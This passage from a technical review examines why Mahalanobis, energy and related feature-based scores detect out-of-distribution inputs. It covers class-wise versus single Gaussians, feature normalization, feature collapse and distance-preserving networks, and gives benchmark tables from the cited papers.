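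The result also holds for the full 2018 method, which uses input perturbation and several layers. Across the 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, the class-wise and single-Gaussian versions differ in AUROC by at most 0.008 when tuned on the same OOD dataset they are tested on. They differ more when tuned on a different OOD dataset, but neither is consistently better. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, the class-wise version has an AUROC of 0.434 and the single-Gaussian version 0.767. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the values are 0.984 and 0.930.

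Algebra shows why such different models can agree. The covariance around the overall mean is S + B, where S is the shared covariance within classes and B is the covariance of the class means. Ten class means can differ in at most nine independent directions. After the features are rescaled so that S is the identity matrix, all class means therefore equal the overall mean in at least 503 of the 512 directions. Both models have the same variance in those directions, so those directions contribute the same amount to both distances.

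Small differences in these directions add up. If OOD features have a standard deviation 10% larger in each of the 503 directions, their average squared distance rises by 0.21 × 503, or about 106. For familiar inputs in a Gaussian class, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 32, less than a third of that rise. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the features of house numbers vary more than those of photographs, even along components where the photographs' features hardly vary.

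This undermines the original explanation of the score. In the Gaussian model, the class probabilities depend only on the nine directions in which the means differ, so a softmax contains no information about the other 503. Density could still be part of the explanation, since features that deviate in directions of small variance may well be improbable. But a single Gaussian models clustered features poorly and still achieves an equal AUROC, so good detection of house numbers is weak evidence for a density model.

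### Subtracting a background Gaussian

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) study "near-OOD" data, which resembles the training data. Such data is harder to detect than, for example, house numbers among photographs. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain similar photographs of different things. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.529 for the single Gaussian.

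Their relative Mahalanobis score combines the two distances that Kamoi and Kobayashi had compared. Let d_k² be the squared distance to class k under the shared covariance, and d_0² the squared distance to the overall mean under the single Gaussian. The score is

s_rel(x) = −min_k (d_k² − d_0²)

Taking logarithms of the two Gaussian densities gives

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ (d_k² − d_0²) + constant

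so the relative score is a likelihood ratio, with the single Gaussian as a stand-in for the density of OOD features. It equals the ordinary score plus d_0², which means that it deliberately departs from the fitted density by rewarding distance from the overall mean.

The algebra above shows that, with K classes, the two distances can differ only in the K − 1 directions that separate the class means, so the subtraction removes everything else. Ren and colleagues observed something similar in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Along the 120 components with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than CIFAR-100 images. Along the remaining components, the distances were about the same for both datasets, and their sum obscured the difference in the first 120.

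They reproduced the problem with simulated data. In one direction, the two classes have means of −1 and 1, the OOD points have means of −3 and 3, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25. In the other 1,023 directions, all points have the same distribution. The OOD means are eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to the OOD points' squared distance on average, but the difference between two random points' squared distances has a standard deviation of about 66. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.8313. The relative score detected every OOD point. The Gaussian assumption is exactly true in this simulation, so a better density model could not have helped.

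On real data, the AUROC values were:

| Training data | OOD data | Network | Plain | Relative | Largest softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Older bacterial DNA | Newer bacterial DNA | Convolutional network | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, not fine-tuned | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
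| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests outside its range | BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests outside its range | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

ViT (an image transformer) and BERT (a language model) were pretrained on large general datasets. The relative score does much better than the plain score before the models are fine-tuned on the familiar data, but slightly worse afterwards in these examples. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

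They also replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows fitted to the features. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of the plain likelihood only from 0.749 to 0.761. A ratio of two Gaussians scored about six points higher than the plain Gaussian likelihood, and also outperformed a ratio of two flows, which had an AUROC of 0.783.

The DNA network is further evidence that the density model should not be judged by classification accuracy. After 50,000 training steps, the network classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly, and the plain score had an AUROC of 0.662. After 500,000 steps, accuracy rose to 85.7%, but the AUROC fell to 0.531.

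The cancellation worsens detection when OOD features differ from familiar ones in directions that do not separate the classes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compared the scores on ImageNet networks. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,049 directions cancel. The relative score lowered the average FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% on two near-OOD collections, but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on three collections less like ImageNet.

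Adjusting the fitted covariance is another possible remedy. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports weak near-OOD results for the plain score on ResNet-18 networks and finds that such an adjustment improves both the plain and relative scores.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

Müller and Hein began by comparing how well the Mahalanobis score detects OOD images with two ImageNet classifiers. One was a SwinV2-B transformer, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. The other was a ViT-B, which classifies 84.5% correctly and was trained with "augreg", a carefully chosen combination of regularization and random changes to the training images. The OOD images came from NINCO, a collection of photographs that its makers inspected to remove anything belonging to an ImageNet class. At the usual threshold, the score wrongly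 accepted 58.2% of these photographs with the SwinV2 and 31.3% with the ViT, so detection was much worse with the more accurate classifier.

They suspected that the SwinV2's features violate the Gaussian assumption, and they began with a prediction about length. If the features z of a class are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, then

P( | ‖z‖² − (tr S + ‖μ‖²) | ≥ ε ) ≤ V / ε², where V = Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i)

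Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, tr S is the sum of the variances, λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, and μ_i is the mean's coordinate in that direction. In the proof, the squared coordinate of z in that direction has mean λ_i + μ_i² and variance 2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i. A Gaussian's coordinates along its principal directions are independent, so summing these means and variances over i gives the mean and variance of ‖z‖². Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability that ‖z‖² is far from its mean.

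For a class centred on the origin with variance 1 in each of the SwinV2's 1,024 feature directions, the feature vectors have a length of about 32 ± 0.7, a variation of 2%. The variation is this small because the variance is spread over many directions. If nine directions carry 70% of the same total variance, the length varies by about 17%.

Müller and Hein avoided this difficulty by drawing samples from the fitted Gaussians and comparing their lengths with those of the real training features. The sampled lengths varied little, while the real ones had heavy tails and varied far more, both between classes and within them. The augreg ViT was an exception, with feature lengths distributed roughly as expected under a Gaussian.

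### Quantile plots and class variances

Müller and Hein compared the features with a Gaussian more directly using quantile plots. For a chosen direction, they subtracted the class mean from each training feature vector, measured how far the result extends in that direction, and divided by the standard deviation. They then plotted the sorted values against those expected from a standard Gaussian, so Gaussian data would lie on a straight diagonal line. In each of three directions, the SwinV2 and a DeiT3 transformer had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would, while the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

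The plots combine all 1,000 classes, so heavy tails could mean either that individual classes are not Gaussian or only that their variances differ. Suppose every class is exactly Gaussian, but half have variance 0.5 and half 1.5. The combined data have variance 1, yet nearly nine times as many values lie more than four standard deviations from the mean as in a single Gaussian with that variance. The wide spread of lengths within single classes is better evidence that the classes are not Gaussian.

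To test for unequal variances, Müller and Hein compared the covariance S_i of each class with the shared S. For a direction u, chosen at random after rescaling the features so that S is the identity, the relative gap between the two variances is

uᵀ A u, where A = S^(−½) (S_i − S) S^(−½)

The average of its square over all directions is [2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²] / [d(d + 2)], where d is the number of features. They averaged this over the classes. If every class's variance were 50% above or below the shared variance in all directions, the result would be 0.5² = 0.25. The SwinV2's value of 0.26 therefore corresponds to a typical deviation of about 51%, and the augreg ViT's 0.05 to about 22%.

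The Mahalanobis score omits the log-determinant term, which would be off by 211 nats for a class with 1.51 times the shared variance in all 1,024 directions.

But a better fit does not reliably mean better detection. These are the deviations for some of the networks, together with FPR95 on NINCO, before and after the correction described below:

| Network | Deviation, before | Deviation, after | FPR95, before | FPR95, after |
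|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |

Before the correction, ConvNeXtV2-B has more than four times the deviation of the augreg ViT but detects slightly more of the NINCO images. Across the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein list both deviation and FPR95, the correlation between the two is about 0.16, and it becomes negative without the augreg ViT.

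The two ViTs at the top of the table make a cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture and pretrained weights and differ only in their fine-tuning on ImageNet. The augreg2 network is slightly more accurate, but its feature lengths vary widely and it accepts more than twice as many NINCO images. So the shape of the features depends heavily on training details that cannot be inferred from accuracy.

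### Why blank images pass as familiar

In the SwinV2, long feature vectors lie far from every class mean and short ones lie close to a class mean, whether or not the image is familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of OOD images from NINCO by a constant, leaving those of familiar images unchanged. Doubling the features reduced FPR95 to zero, while halving them raised it to about 100%. It stayed there for smaller factors, including zero, which places every OOD image's feature vector at the origin.

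This explains why the score often fails on simple synthetic images. An image of a single colour, such as black, has no edges or textures, so the network's activations are often small, the feature vector is short, and the image scores as familiar. Of 17 kinds of synthetic image, the score failed on ten with the SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP-based ViT, where failure means accepting at least 10% of the images of that kind.

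Müller and Hein point out that accepting everything near the origin contradicts the intuition of tight clusters around the class means. But points near the origin could be accepted even if the features were exactly Gaussian, for the same reason as in the typicality argument. Familiar inputs would lie about 32 units from their class mean, so if that mean were 25 units from the origin, the density would be higher at the origin than at almost all of them.

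### Dividing features by their length

*Mahalanobis++* corrects this by dividing every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and doing the same for each test image. This keeps only the vector's direction, so short OOD vectors can no longer pass as in-distribution merely because they are short. The failures on synthetic images disappeared for the SwinV2, the CLIP-based ViT and a ConvNeXtV2.

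Müller and Hein tested the correction on 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives the average FPR95 over all of them, on five OOD collections together and on NINCO, which is one of the five:

| Score | Five collections | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 34.9% | 42.9% |
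| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized features | 38.9% | 43.2% |

On the five collections, normalization improved the plain score for 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were two ViTs trained with augreg and a ResNet-50. The energy score did no better on average than the largest softmax probability.

The ResNet-50 results show that a feature vector's length can also be useful. Normalization lowered the model's FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near-OOD collections but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the other collections. For the augreg ViT, normalization did not change the fit of the shared covariance, but it raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7%.

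### Whether normalization repairs the density model

There is fairly strong evidence that the Gaussians fit better after normalization. The quantile plots of SwinV2 and DeiT3 are closer to a straight line, and the class variances are more alike. Müller and Hein also found that the familiar test images that the SwinV2 detector wrongly rejects came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 afterwards. They say that a perfect fit would draw the rejections evenly from all 1,000 classes. With 50 test images per class, though, chance would spread 2,500 rejections over only about 918 classes. The normalized model is closer to that figure but still rejects images from some classes too often.

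However, the normalized features cannot be exactly Gaussian in the full space. They all lie on a sphere of radius one, and a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix assigns zero probability to that sphere. This matters less in high dimensions, where the length of a Gaussian vector often varies by only a few percent. A tight cluster on a sphere is also nearly flat, so a Gaussian with one dimension fewer could describe it well.

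Restricting each fitted Gaussian to the sphere and dividing by its integral there gives a proper density on the sphere. That integral depends on where the class mean lies relative to the sphere and to the directions of large variance, so it can differ between classes even though they share a covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis score omits this difference and therefore does not necessarily rank inputs by their density on the sphere.

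It certainly does not rank them by the density of the original features. The vectors z and 1,000z have the same normalized score, although no feature vector in the training data may be remotely as long as the second. The density of a vector of length r in d dimensions is

p(z) = f(r, u) / r^(d−1)

where u is its direction and f is the joint density of length and direction. Normalization discards r altogether. In 1,024 dimensions, if two vectors have the same f but one is half as long, the shorter one has a density 2¹⁰²³ times as high, a difference of 709 nats. The true density of the original features could therefore favour short vectors as well, and a perfect model of it might still accept blank images.

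Normalization improves the ranking for most networks by changing the density the model describes to one over directions alone. The model fits this density better than it fit the original one, but not exactly. The improvement in detection does not track the improvement in fit. After normalization, the SwinV2 has an FPR95 of 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT without normalization, although the SwinV2's variance deviation is still more than twice the ViT's.

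### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The score proposed in *MahaVar* starts from normalized features and moves further away from the Gaussian density. It adds a term for how much the squared distances to the different class means vary:

s(x) = −min_k d_k² + α · variance over k of d_k²

The variance is large when an image is much closer to one class mean than to the others, as familiar images usually are. Suppose one image has squared distances of 10, 50 and 50 from three class means, and another has 10, 70 and 70. The Gaussian density is slightly lower at the second image, but the variance is 800 instead of 356, so with α = 0.05 the second image scores about 22 points higher.

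The theory behind this score does not assume Gaussian features either. It relies on neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull the features of each class close to their mean and to space the means evenly. These are the results for ImageNet, averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 0.878 | 47.4% |
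| Variance alone | 0.599 | 88.9% |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 44.7% |

The variance alone is a weak detector, and its contribution is modest compared with that of normalization. The gain is smallest for the ViT-B. The theory predicts this because a thousand evenly spaced means need at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT-B has only 768 features. The value of α was chosen using validation images from OpenImage-O, one of the OOD test sets.

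In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained in three ways and on fine-tuned ViTs, using CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet as training data. They judged each score by how well it ranked correctly classified familiar images above OOD ones. Normalization improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the ViTs, but even the normalized version was rarely in the best group. On ImageNet networks, though, the normalized version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6%.

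Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results also complicate Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding about small variances. When they removed the directions of small variance from the convolutional networks' features, the Mahalanobis score improved in 50 of 64 comparisons. These directions can help detect house numbers with one network but add mostly noise with another. The best scores varied with how tightly the features cluster and how different the OOD images are, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier stress that these associations may not be causal.

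Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, compared scores from a classifier with density-based scores from a generative model. They made OOD data by altering electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity, for example by shuffling the electrodes, changing the sampling rate, or filtering out low or high frequencies. The classifier's scores, which included the energy score and the largest softmax probability, largely failed to detect the changes. The generative model's scores, which included likelihood and typicality, did considerably better, and improved as the changes became more severe. In two clinical prediction tasks, however, both kinds of score helped predict when the classifier would be wrong.

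## 2020 to 2026: Why the density of features is not the density of inputs

Even a perfect fit would give only the density of the features, but the claim about the Mahalanobis and energy scores concerns the density of the inputs. The third step, from features to inputs, can still fail because a classifier maps many different inputs to the same feature vector.

### Many inputs, one feature vector

Suppose the training inputs have two coordinates that follow independent standard Gaussians, so they cluster around (0, 0). The network's only feature is the first coordinate, φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁. There is one class, the feature is exactly Gaussian, and the Mahalanobis score is −x₁². The log densities in the table are relative to their highest values:

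| Input | Feature | Mahalanobis score | Log density of the feature | Log density of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5,000 |

The input (0, 100) lies a hundred standard deviations from the centre of the training data, yet it gets the best possible score and outranks the quite ordinary input (1, 0). The density of the feature adds up the density of all inputs that share it:

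p_Z(x₁) = ∫ p(x₁, t) dt

The log density of a single input has a further term:

log p(x₁, x₂) = log p_Z(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

This additional term accounts for the entire 5,000-nat difference. A better model of the features cannot recover that difference, because any function of the features gives (0, 0) and (0, 100) the same score.

An image classifier loses far more than one coordinate. A ReLU network that turns 3,072 colour values into 512 features is linear within each of its regions, so in each region the image can change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the features.

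If the feature map is invertible, the input density equals the feature density times the absolute value of the map's Jacobian determinant, as in a normalizing flow. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂/10) sends (0, 100) to (0, 10). The second feature now has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the point is still a hundred standard deviations out. The determinant is 0.1 everywhere, so ranking points by density gives the same order in both spaces. If the determinant varies, the order can change, but multiplying by its absolute value still recovers the input density, a correction that isn't available when the map is many-to-one.

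### Why classifiers discard information

If the label depends only on x₁, training does not require the network to keep x₂. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) discusses almost the same example. The label is the sign of x₁, with a small chance of a flip, so the best classifier ignores x₂ and makes the same prediction for (1, 1000) and (1, 0). The training data do not determine whether a detector should flag this difference, because that depends on what x₂ represents. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet.

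Weight decay can actively remove such information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear example in which the input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is −1 or 1, a is a fixed direction and s is noise independent of the label. The network computes features z = Ax and classifies them, with a penalty on large weights. Weights in directions perpendicular to a add to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best A ignores those directions. An OOD input that differs from a familiar one only in these directions therefore has the same features.

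The argument also requires the noise in the ignored directions to be unrelated to the noise along a. If x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, then x₂ alone carries no information about the label y, but x₁ − x₂ equals y, so a good classifier would keep x₂.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term "feature collapse" for when a network gives OOD inputs the same features as familiar ones. A network's accuracy does not show whether this has happened. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks that classify a simple two-dimensional dataset equally well and finds collapse in only one of them.

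### Training that preserves distances

One remedy is to stop the network from shrinking distances too much. A feature map is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out the map φ = x₁ in the example, since (0, 0) and (0, 100) are 100 apart but have the same feature. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

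Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method of 2020, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with a value K_c for each class c, which falls as the features move away from the centre of the class. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

This pushes the gradient of the summed values towards length one, so that the output responds to some change in the input, but not necessarily to every change. For example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length one everywhere but ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that collapse seems mathematically possible under their penalty and call their explanation of its success "speculative". They report that DUQ matches or beats a deep ensemble (a group of separately trained networks) at detecting SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10, and MNIST images after training on FashionMNIST. *Nonparametric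 Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the gradient penalty, and uses spectral normalization instead.

Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch a vector. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses it in the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input x to the correction g(x) that the block computes. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, the triangle inequality gives

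(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖[x + g(x)] − [x′ + g(x′)]‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

so the block cannot merge two inputs. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold.

It also applies only to blocks that keep the number of coordinates the same. The network in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) maps 3,072 input dimensions to 640 features, and no such map can satisfy the lower bound for all pairs of images. The bound could hold on a smaller set, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, notes that real data usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. But OOD inputs need not lie near that surface. Reversible networks can guarantee both bounds,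 though van Amersfoort and colleagues note that these networks need much more memory and can be hard to train.

SNGP and van Amersfoort and colleagues' method of 2021 both feed the features to a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The 2021 paper compares constrained and unconstrained networks, with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data:

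| Gaussian-process method | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy | AUROC, unconstrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 95.7% | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 95.6% | 0.876 | 93.7% |

The unconstrained SV-DKL network classifies 93.6% of photographs correctly but detects house numbers no better than chance. The missing constraint may not be the only cause, because the unconstrained networks also use an older design, VGG-19, while the constrained ones are WideResNets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the loss for the Gaussian process also rewards features that lie close together, so collapse may be worse here than in an ordinary classifier.

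*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021) comes closest to the scores of Lee and colleagues and of Morteza and Li. It combines residual connections with spectral normalization, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and uses the density of the mixture as its score. The paper presents feature density as a stand-in for uncertainty only "under important assumptions about the feature space". *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports results for DDU of 89.6 on SVHN and 92.1 on LSUN, against 82.9 and 86.5 for an ensemble, where higher is better. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that SNGP matches a deep ensemble at OOD detection with little more computation than one network requires. These results suggest that the methods work as detectors, but they do not isolate the effect of preserving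 distances.

A bi-Lipschitz map does not preserve the ranking by density either. An invertible map in 3,072 dimensions might stretch every distance by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Its log-determinant can still differ between two points by up to 3,072 × log(1.1/0.9), or about 616 nats, which is enough to reverse the order of many pairs. The distances are also of doubtful value because they compare images pixel by pixel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that such distances are less meaningful for images, which is why they use a feature extractor.

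### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues against the whole practice of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features. A logit-based score measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, an image of an aeroplane may have the features that a network uses to tell cats from dogs, and the network may then confidently label it a cat.

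They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as OOD data. The network classified 95% of images from these classes correctly, but the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The training task had not required the network to learn to distinguish cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information the features of larger networks had lost. They took two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet, and for each OOD collection they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate familiar features from OOD ones. The oracle is trained on labelled examples of both, which no ordinary detector has. It still made errors when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar photographs of other things. They call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC "irreducible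 error", which no score computed from these features can remove.

The principle is sound because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score computed from the features can have a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio of the two feature distributions. This includes scores computed from the logits, since logits are computed from the features. But a linear classifier may not reach that limit. Suppose familiar features follow a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, and OOD features have the same mean but 21% more variance in every direction. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, while the Mahalanobis score reaches about 0.98. Kamoi and Kobayashi found larger variance of this kind in the features of house numbers. The oracle's shortfall can therefore overestimate the irreducible error.

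Another part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the comparison. Li and colleagues computed principal components from familiar and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the ViTs. But selecting the components requires the OOD data. With one of the ViTs, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

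Logit-based scores also have a problem, because familiar images can be ambiguous and OOD images can look clear-cut. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, and logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance on images of striped surfaces from Textures. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based scores, including the energy score, had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

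Li and colleagues found even higher FPR95 values for a language model that classifies how two sentences are related, above 95% on one OOD dataset, SNLI, and above 92% on another, QNLI. The SNLI result is a less serious failure than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and there is little reason for a network to reject examples it classifies correctly.

### What the proposed remedies change

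Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies, though not the distance-preserving networks:

- **Combining features and logits.** Adding the Mahalanobis score to the largest softmax probability helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If familiar and OOD features coincide, their logits do too.
- **Training on outliers.** This improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on MNIST. It also cost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on altered images that the network should still have classified.
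- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In the limit of infinite data it vanishes, although OOD inputs still exist. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra class for OOD inputs.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "other" class, recognized bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
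- **Larger networks and more data.** These help, but slowly. Even a very large ViT pretrained on internet-scale data left an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

They also test density models. They fit Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replace the fitted covariances with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar data gets worse, while OOD detection steadily improves. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring points by their density under the correct model gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes the density rank smaller values higher. That is the best possible ranking for these two distributions, and it raises the AUROC to about 0.921.

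Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but conclude that researchers should develop methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their experiments show that a classifier's features can lack the information a detector needs, but not that this happens in every application. The size of the loss varies greatly between OOD collections.

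### Training images from a single domain

The loss should be greatest when all training images share a domain, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. The fact that an image is a slide then does not help to tell one kind of tissue from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a theorem about this case. They divide the input into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other, and assume that x_y determines the label y. They also assume that training finds features z that retain all information about the label and minimize

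I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The theorem states that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the features reveal nothing about the domain features.

Since z retains all information about the label y, I(z; y) is fixed, and training can only reduce I(x; z). For features computed without randomness, I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), which cannot fall below H(y) because z determines y. At the minimum, H(z) = H(y), so y also determines z, and the features are a one-to-one relabeling of y. Since the label is independent of x_d, the features are too.

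The assumptions are strong, because a network that met them would discard everything except the label, including all differences between images of the same class. Real training minimizes cross-entropy instead of this loss, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur. Mutual information also describes only the inputs that occur in training, so features could be independent of x_d across all microscope slides and still change sharply for a house number. The theorem therefore implies that detection fails only under the further assumption that the network also ignores x_d outside the training range.

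Their experiments use 11 single-domain datasets, with a third of the classes held out as "in-domain" OOD data. The "out-of-domain" OOD data come from eight other collections, including SVHN, MNIST and chest X-rays. In both papers by Yang and colleagues, FPR95 appears to have the roles reversed. The 2026 paper defines it as the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images, and its figures for the Colon dataset match those of 2025. Lower is still better. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50, the results were:

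| Method | Average, in-domain | Average, out-of-domain | Colon, in-domain | Colon, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

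The averages leave out Rock, a dataset of mineral photographs with unusual outliers. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to nearby training features. The filter first rejects images that are far from the training data in the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a very wide range of images. It then applies a detector to the classifier's own features.

On Colon, which consists of microscope images of tissue, the energy score does very badly on images from other domains, but the Mahalanobis score does much better with the same network. The features must therefore contain much information about the domain that the energy score does not use. Yang and colleagues note that good detection proves that the information is present, but it may be present even when detection is poor. The softmax FPR95 on MNIST was 38.2%. The paper's abstract gives it as 53%, which is actually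 the softmax average over all eight collections.

### When distance and energy scores both fail

Yang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of complete loss. They divide the feature space into a "class subspace", which contains most of the variance and separates the classes, and the directions perpendicular to it. For both familiar and OOD inputs, τ² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the perpendicular part of the features, while ε measures how far the two groups differ within the class subspace. If τ² and ε are both small, familiar and OOD inputs should get similar scores.

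For the nearest-neighbour distance, the theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions (the average amount by which scores must move to turn one into the other) by ε + 4τ². The squared term cannot be right. Suppose all familiar features lie exactly at their class means, and each OOD feature vector lies a distance τ = 0.1 from a mean in a perpendicular direction. Then ε is zero and the bound is 0.04, but the scores differ by 0.1. The proof supports a term proportional to τ instead, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

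The bound for the energy score is more informative. If the last layer has weight matrix W, and η is the most by which it can stretch a perpendicular vector, the scores differ by at most about

‖W‖ ε + ητ

This follows because the energy score never changes by more than the length of the change in the logits. If the perpendicular directions have no effect on the logits, η is zero and the second term vanishes.

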